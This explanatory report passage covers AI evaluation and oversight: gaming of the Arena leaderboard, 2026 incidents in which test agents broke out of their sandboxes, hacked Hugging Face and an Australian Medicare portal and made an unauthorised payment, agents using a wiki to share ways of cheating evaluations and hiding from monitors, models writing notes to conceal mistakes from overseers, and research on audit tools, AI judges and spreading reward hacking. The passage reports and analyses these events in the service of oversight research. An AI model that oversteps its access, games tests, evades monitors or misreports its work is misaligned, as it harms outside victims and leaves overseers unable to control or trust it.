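| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap, only the site's capacity |
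| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list of all models retired from blind comparisons |

The changes respond more directly to the Llama 4 episode. A developer that launches a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the version on the site and the released version are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let a developer choose the standing instructions given to a public model under test, but the October version drops that permission.

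Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it comes from anonymous tests before release. It originally promised to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes came in. The later rule covers every model tested this way, but it replaces the 2,000-vote threshold with "enough fresh votes". The label deals with the selection effect reasonably well if readers notice it.

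### Training a model to please voters

More votes won't correct a rating that a developer has inflated by training its model to suit voters' tastes. If voters like long answers with many bullet points, new voters will probably like them too, and the rating will stay inflated.

The site's operators supplied much of the evidence for such tastes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published a second ranking that corrects for an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold text. The method estimates how much each feature helps win votes and removes that advantage from the ratings. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues call the effect of style on perceived quality significant. They noticed that newer models seemed more emotional, so they extended the correction to emojis and tone.

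Such corrections cover only the features that someone has thought to count. Counting emojis, for example, would not catch a model that praises a bad business plan in plain prose. Adjusting for length can also overcorrect, since a longer answer may win because it contains something useful.

Singh and colleagues tested whether a developer could benefit from training on the site's data. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, identical except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena. The copies then answered 500 difficult questions that Arena users had asked, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

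| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 points under the rating formula, ten times the selection effect in the example with 27 variants. The operators objected that no humans voted in this experiment. This is a serious limitation because model judges have their own biases, and a real gain on the site might be much smaller.

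The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the copies had learned to do well on Arena without getting better in general. But a multiple-choice test could easily miss an improvement in answering real requests, which customers want. The experiment is good evidence that Arena's data is valuable to a developer, but weaker evidence that models trained on it are worse than they look.

### The company behind the site in late 2026

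The operators turned the project into a company in April 2025 and promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company, Arena Intelligence, has since raised $450 million in three rounds. The first two raised $100 million and $150 million (Bort, 2026, *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the third, of $200 million, in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

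Arena's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how users rate their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million about six months earlier.

TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* credits the ranking with influencing funding, product launches and publicity. The Next Web (2026) reported in January that developers consulted it before releases. The site was still adding new models in December, including MiniMax-M4, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). None of these accounts measures whether a higher rank brings more sales or investment, so the ranking's effect on the market remains a widely shared impression.

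Chatbot Arena's general ranking may matter less to buyers than to the press. Businesses increasingly want to know which model suits their work, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports. More specialised voting sites have also appeared. *DSArena* (2026) has users vote on data-science reports, and describes Copilot Arena for programmers and SciArena for scientific questions. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched a competitor that ranks models separately by voters' region, profession and age, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

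Arena has moved beyond public votes. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) records a ranking for factual accuracy in July, followed two weeks later by AutoEvals, which uses models trained on millions of past votes to predict which answers people would prefer. Predicting preferences is faster than waiting for votes, but it lacks the fresh human judgement that made the site hard to game. A developer that learned what the predictor rewards could train for it directly.

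In October the company added an Alignment Index, which measures whether AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. IT之家 quotes the company's argument that the world needs a neutral third party to check such behaviour.

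### Can it be neutral towards its customers?

Arena has the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had when factories paid them, but less freedom to act on it. An auditor could simply invent a reading, whereas to favour a customer Arena would have to interfere with the votes or with how it turns them into ratings. Outsiders can check some of its work because it publishes its rating software and part of its data. No public evidence shows that a developer has paid for a higher ranking.

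The conflict matters more for decisions that outsiders can't check with their own calculations, such as how much private testing to allow. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, says customers pay based on the number of comparisons, votes and requests they use. A cap on private variants could therefore cost Arena money, and it is among the reforms the company hasn't adopted. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the site allowed private testing before it had anything to sell.

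Arena also has a commercial reason to stay honest. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that doubts about the public ranking would hurt the paid service too. Because ratings are relative, moving one customer up also moves others down, which gives them good reason to complain.

This protection is weaker for the Alignment Index. Arena could adopt a lenient definition of an unauthorised action that made every developer's agents look safer, and none of its customers would have a reason to object. Publishing the test records, or letting an unpaid evaluator rescore a sample of them, would make this easier to detect. For the main ranking, the most useful reform is still to publish the score of every variant a developer tests, which Singh and colleagues put first.

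## The agent incidents of 2026: scrutiny by victims, rivals, staff, press and markets

Arena's voters see only the answers that the site shows them. In 2026 other outsiders began checking AI companies' work. Some did so unwillingly, because agents that the companies were training or testing had got into their computers. A victim's security team, independent researchers, reporters, company staff and an Australian senator each revealed part of what had happened, with nobody in charge. How quickly an incident came to light depended heavily on who could notice it.

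### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models, with safeguards reduced, could exploit software weaknesses. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

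The timeline below combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanges messages without permission, and agents reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but the evaluation continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
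| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload a shared service, then repairs it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation | OpenAI |
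| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI, which notifies Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The company's later timeline makes that less impressive, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The people who handled the 5 July incident also hadn't understood what another team saw in May.

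In its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. A victim with less expertise might have abandoned the analysis once it was blocked.

The announcement prompted a lot of other scrutiny. OpenAI paused some model work, delayed its Astra model and invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate on limited terms. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Fifteen states demanded that it preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

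### The Medicare breach stayed hidden for months

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending. On 19 June it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

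Nearly 100 pages of emails and texts, released after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, show what happened next, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

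*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that by 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the delay. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

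| Time from the break-in until | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed it | 4 days or less | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 9 or 10 days | 83 days |
| The public knew of the attack | 5 days | Up to 97 days |
| The public knew OpenAI's agents were responsible | 10 days | Up to 97 days |

It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI was simply more candid with one victim than the other.

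Hugging Face had already gone public and called in law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly stay quiet once it recognised the agents as its own. Services Australia, however, knew nothing of its breach until OpenAI's email arrived 83 days later. OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Better monitoring could shorten the time to detection, while a reporting deadline would affect only the time between detection and notification.

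### Researchers and reporters uncovered the wiki

In a third case, the press provided most of the scrutiny. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page.

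The activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. This evidence is circumstantial, but unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story in September. It denied that company lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives.

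Each channel supplied something the others lacked. The moderators saw strange edits but could not establish what OpenAI knew. The researchers found the pattern in public records. The employees could describe what had happened inside the company, and Reuters let them do so anonymously.

On 16 September, OpenAI responded by publishing a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (behaviour that a model's developers did not intend), along with six reports. By 16 October its list had grown to 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), which are separate from the British institute's 19 unsanctioned actions. Most of the cases dated from May or June, like the Medicare breach, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

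The 19 cases vary widely. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. Others had no outside victim. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model in training that left notes telling itself to feel no obligation to be subservient, which happened 27 times. Another model wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes from the person overseeing it.

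The list is useful evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. OpenAI chooses what to publish, and a rise in reported cases could mean worse behaviour, better monitoring or greater openness. A company that publishes no such list might have fewer incidents or might not be looking for them.

### Staff who speak to outsiders

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

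The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent METR, what their agreements allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar material. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the effect on colleagues may be the same, because someone unsure what they are allowed to share will probably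 say less.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers. Under the Act, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

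These protections suit someone who knows of a clear and very serious danger. They help much less when someone sees an ambiguous warning sign, such as agents leaving messages on an obscure wiki. An evaluator might be the best person to interpret such a sign, so it would help to add qualified evaluators to the list of protected recipients, provided they could keep the developer's secrets.

### Rivals as testers

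In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests for misaligned behaviour on the other's models, in simulated settings with some safeguards disabled. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that no model was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most of the qualities tested, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially by cooperating more with harmful requests.

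The result for o3 makes the exercise more credible, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it. Rivals also have advantages as testers because they have skilled staff, know the usual tricks and have built tests the other company hasn't trained its models against.

Rival companies also have reasons to go easy on each other. A company that publishes a harsh finding can expect one in return, and both suffer if customers decide that AI agents are unsafe. Rivals might instead overstate each other's faults, so readers need the test records to detect either bias.

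The pilot covered models already on public sale, so a repeat on the same terms would not have included the internal research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. Cross-testing such a model would mean showing unreleased work to a competitor, which companies will resist more strongly than outside evaluation.

The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta after July suggest another way rivals affect each other. Once one company admits that its agents escaped, others have less to lose by admitting the same and more to lose if someone else finds out first.

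### Watchdogs that grade companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to make companies' safety practices comparable. Outside experts use public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent existential risks.

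Letter grades are easy for the press and the public to use, and a company can see which missing policies lowered its grade. But the experts grade mainly what a company says about itself. They can notice that a company has no whistleblowing policy, but not that its on-call staff ignored an alarm. A company might also improve its grade by publishing better documents without changing how it runs its tests.

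The Nightingale collective's method doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, so it complements the index. Agents that reach the internet leave traces on other people's websites, and anyone with the patience can look for those traces. The method can't find misbehaviour that stays on the developer's own computers.

### Insurers and customers

Insurers have a financial reason to assess how dangerous a product is before they cover it, but some have tried to avoid covering AI instead. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. The requests came before the agent incidents, so they reflect a wider worry about claims that insurers can't price.

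When an insurer excludes AI risks from a policy, businesses that use AI bear more of the risk themselves and may ask developers for better evidence. But the insurer then has no further reason to inspect those risks. Covering them would do much more for oversight, because the insurer might demand an audit, charge more for weak controls or refuse to renew. However, it would need enough data on past losses to set a premium.

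The incidents supplied little of that data. Hugging Face, the victim with the clearest commercial grievance, accepted OpenAI's help instead of publicly blaming it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the usual filters for defensive work. This was probably sensible for both firms, but other customers and insurers can't learn the cost of the damage from private cooperation between a developer and its victim.

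Investors and customers also react to a company's overall prospects. Even if they care about safety, revenue or a share price could fall because a rival has a better model, so a fall is poor evidence of what they thought about an incident. The delay to Astra was a more direct commercial cost, which OpenAI imposed on itself.

### What disclosure laws add

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to publish safety frameworks.

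Neither deadline would necessarily have helped Australia. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident and the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53, for example, covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that steals non-public statistics without hurting anyone would probably fall outside both provisions.

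The reports also go to officials rather than to the victim. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach and required notice to the victim, Services Australia would have learned of the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach, which was up to 54 days.

The European rules are stricter on paper. The Next Web reports that the EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports also go to authorities, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received one about the wiki but wouldn't say when. OpenAI's argument that no clear standard existed is partly persuasive, because a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

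*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter can stay anonymous, and whether the system covers events that could have caused harm but didn't. The last choice matters most for agents, because if the system covers only actual harm, escapes that would have given warning of a later injury may go unreported.

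### When everyone can watch

Scrutiny by victims works best for attacks on well-defended targets. Hugging Face had a capable security team, whereas the Medicare portal's operators didn't spot the agent. Victims' scrutiny hardly works at all for warning signs inside a company, such as the notes models wrote to themselves about hiding mistakes, because these leave outsiders nothing to find.

Dramatic incidents also attract more attention. The break-in at Hugging Face led to a subpoena and two long technical reports. A model that writes itself instructions to deceive its overseer may be a more important sign of future trouble, but there is no victim to complain and no stolen data to count.

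Having many observers can even make each of them less likely to act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* people see something suspicious, each would gain *b* if anyone reported it, and reporting costs the person who does it *c*. If they can't coordinate and all reason alike, each will report just often enough that the others are indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that nobody reports is then

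*(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))*

If the burden of reporting is a fifth of what each person would gain, the chance that nobody reports is 4% with two observers and about 17% with ten. Real observers differ more than the model assumes. A journalist gains from publishing and a victim wants to limit its losses, so either may act when an ordinary bystander wouldn't. The model fits best where nobody has a special motive, as when a visitor comes across odd edits on an old wiki.

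Publicity may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI's list gave critics 19 incidents to quote, which a company could avoid by publishing nothing. So far, exposure seems to have led to more disclosure, since OpenAI's framework followed the Reuters story and other companies' admissions followed the attack on Hugging Face. That could change if disclosure leads to costly lawsuits. One remedy would be to adapt the system used in American aviation, where pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported in time. A similar system for AI would need to exclude serious breaches, or companies could use a report to escape responsibility.

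Despite these weaknesses, dispersed scrutiny is very hard to shut down. In the United States, officials could reportedly stop the federal testing centre's public reports with one instruction, but nobody had that power over the people who exposed the agent incidents. After the July attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. Researchers and a news agency exposed the wiki anyway, and the Australian correspondence became public because a senator in another country asked for it.

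## Models that judge and audit other models

Many evaluators have more material than people can read, as did the investigators who had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse OpenAI's records. One automated audit can produce 362 conversations with a single model, which would take a person about 60 hours to read at ten minutes each. An AI judge can read them within a few hours, at a price that lets an evaluator repeat the audit for every new version. But AI judges make mistakes, often the same ones as the models they judge.

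### An audit with Petri

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses three models: a target, which is the model under test, an auditor that talks to it, and a judge that scores the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, describes an audit that runs roughly like this:

1. A person describes a concern in a paragraph of ordinary English, called a seed. One of the 170 or so built-in seeds concerns flattery of a user who is having a manic episode.
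2. The auditor makes a plan, invents the user and writes the target's standing instructions. If the scenario needs email or a database, the auditor makes up the tool and its replies.
3. The auditor plays the user for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 qualities, such as deception or flattery, and cites the messages that justify each score.
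5. People sort the transcripts by score and read the worst.

Because the auditor can go back and try another approach, Petri is good at finding bad behaviour but poor at measuring how common it is. If the target encourages the manic user only on the auditor's fourth approach, the audit shows that this can happen, but ordinary users might hardly ever see it. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds.

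### What the audits have found

Anthropic's first trial of its tool covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was rated the least misaligned overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic warned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

The transcripts were more informative than the ranking. In one set of scenarios, the target worked as an agent in a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing in its documents. Several models tried to report the company to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, which a score for "whistleblowing" alone would not have revealed. Anthropic suspects these models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

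Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) made the ranking harder to attribute to favouritism by using two auditors, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With 181 seeds, each target took part in 362 conversations and received 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well and better than the rest. Grok 4 stood out for acting without being asked and then misdescribing what it had done.

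The new version also included changes to make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Among Claude models, these produced a median reduction of 47% in how often targets remarked on being tested, but they also hid some temptations so well that the targets missed them. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) later gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. This raised the transcripts' "realism win rate" against real conversations from 4.6% to 32.8%, so even the improved audits could usually be distinguished from real use.

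Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Britain's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*) to keep the tool independent of any AI company. Anthropic no longer controls the code, but whoever runs an audit still chooses the auditor and judge models. In Meridian's example, two Claude models audit and judge a model from OpenAI.

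### Checking the checkers

Bloom, a related tool that Petri 3.0 incorporates, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on ten models instructed to behave oddly, each paired with a normal version. The tool distinguished the two models in nine of the pairs. It failed on the tenth, where the odd behaviour was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as much, so there was no difference to detect.

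They also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model judges. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as the humans). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus could easily be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The 0.86 is probably also slightly too high, because Opus was the best of 11 judges and the researchers had refined their instructions by studying the errors of these two Claude models. GPT-5 was less consistent and often gave the same transcript different scores.

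A harder test is whether an automated auditor can find a problem that nobody has described to it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An investigator agent (a different program from Petri) then examined each model. The agent could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which generated a wide variety of prompts for the target, raised this to just over 50%.

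The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. It reliably found flattery, which appears in nearly every reply, but often missed behaviours that need a trigger, such as giving gushing feedback only to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The models were also fairly small and their quirks artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model. Still, such an agent's failure to find hidden behaviours is weak evidence that a model has none.

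Some checks on judges are very small. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) had a person review ten transcripts for each of three judges. One judge agreed with the reviewer on seven, and the researchers attributed the disagreement to the reviewer misreading the scoring guide. They say the check was meant only to catch gross errors. That limited aim is reasonable, since even ten agreements out of ten random transcripts would be compatible with a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time.

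### Order, length and familiar style

Early research on model judges found that swapping the order of two answers could change the verdict, and that judges favoured long answers. Newer judges do better, but unevenly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the answers changed the verdict 32% of the time for a small Qwen model and 12% to 15% of the time for stronger judges from MiniMax. The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this made three judges less accurate, by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points, on a set of deliberately tricky pairs.

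The evidence on whether model judges favor longer answers is mixed. *Judging the Judges* found that Llama and two other models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, but it used only one scoring guide and one measure of length. Evaluators have to test each judge on their own task, because they can't rely on a published figure to correct for its bias.

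It is harder to show that a judge prefers its own style, because it may prefer its own answers because they are better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The same models also took the questions as a multiple-choice test, which showed how accurate each one was and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's.

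The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test (51% against 41%). The pattern held for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy. Keeping a model from judging itself is therefore not enough, because it may also favour models from the same family and others that resemble it.

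### Correcting a judge's error rate

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 outputs and flags 600 of them, or 6%. It would be natural to report that 6% of the outputs are bad. But suppose people have checked the judge's work and found that it catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

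*true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)*

Here that is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. The 10,000 outputs then divide up as follows.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 312 | 288 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 78 | 9,322 | 9,400 |
| Total | 390 | 9,610 | 10,000 |

Although the judge correctly passes 97% of good outputs, nearly half its flags are false because good outputs far outnumber bad ones. As *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows, the share of false flags rises as the behaviour becomes rarer, and the behaviour that safety evaluators most want to find is usually rare.

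The correction depends heavily on the 3% false-flag rate. If that rate were really 5%, the true rate would be 1.3% instead of 3.9%. An evaluator who checked 100 good outputs and found three false flags could not rule out a false-flag rate of 8%, which would make the formula give a negative answer. Checking 2,000 good outputs would narrow the estimate of the true rate to between 3% and 5%, if the catch rate were known exactly. Automation greatly reduces the work people have to do, but a substantial amount remains.

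A weak judge makes the correction almost useless. If the judge above caught only 10% of bad outputs, a one-percentage-point error in the flag rate would move the estimate by 14 points, compared with 1.3 points at an 80% catch rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge flags nothing, an evaluator learns almost nothing about how many failures there were.

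A judge's error rates also have to hold for the outputs under test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide which pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. People had checked the judge on 164 pairs, where it recognised 87% of the matches and 97% of the non-matches. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of these paired comments from two human reviewers, but none of the 164 did, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not tested whether the rates carried over. Safety evaluators make a similar assumption when they check a judge on last year's models and then use it on newer ones.

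### Why five judges may be worth one and a half

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, and language models often do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

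Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A judge that makes the same mistake as a weaker model marks the mistake correct, so weaker models got inflated scores, especially those from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the judge marked right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. This method is crude, and a judge that follows the other model's reasoning might sometimes notice its own error. But the problem is worst when a new model is stronger than any available judge, which is when evaluators most need help.

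A simple formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth, if every pair's errors have the same correlation *ρ*:

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 between them are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

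Measured correlations are somewhat lower than 0.6 when the judges come from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which made its nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected for independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, ran judges in 21 configurations that were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If the between-family correlation applied to Petri 2.0's three judges, they would be worth about 1.8. This is only a rough guide because the tasks are very different, but it suggests that going from one judge to three from different companies is worthwhile and that ten more would add little.

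Panels can still be useful, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel did better than any of its members. The danger is treating a unanimous verdict as if several people had reached it separately. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends drawing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each one's assessment before it sees the others'. That would stop judges from copying each other, but they could still make the same mistake if they learned it from similar data.

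### Cheating that spreads among agents

Judges increasingly work alongside other agents, and their verdicts can affect what those agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would always fail. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task and forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking that rule.

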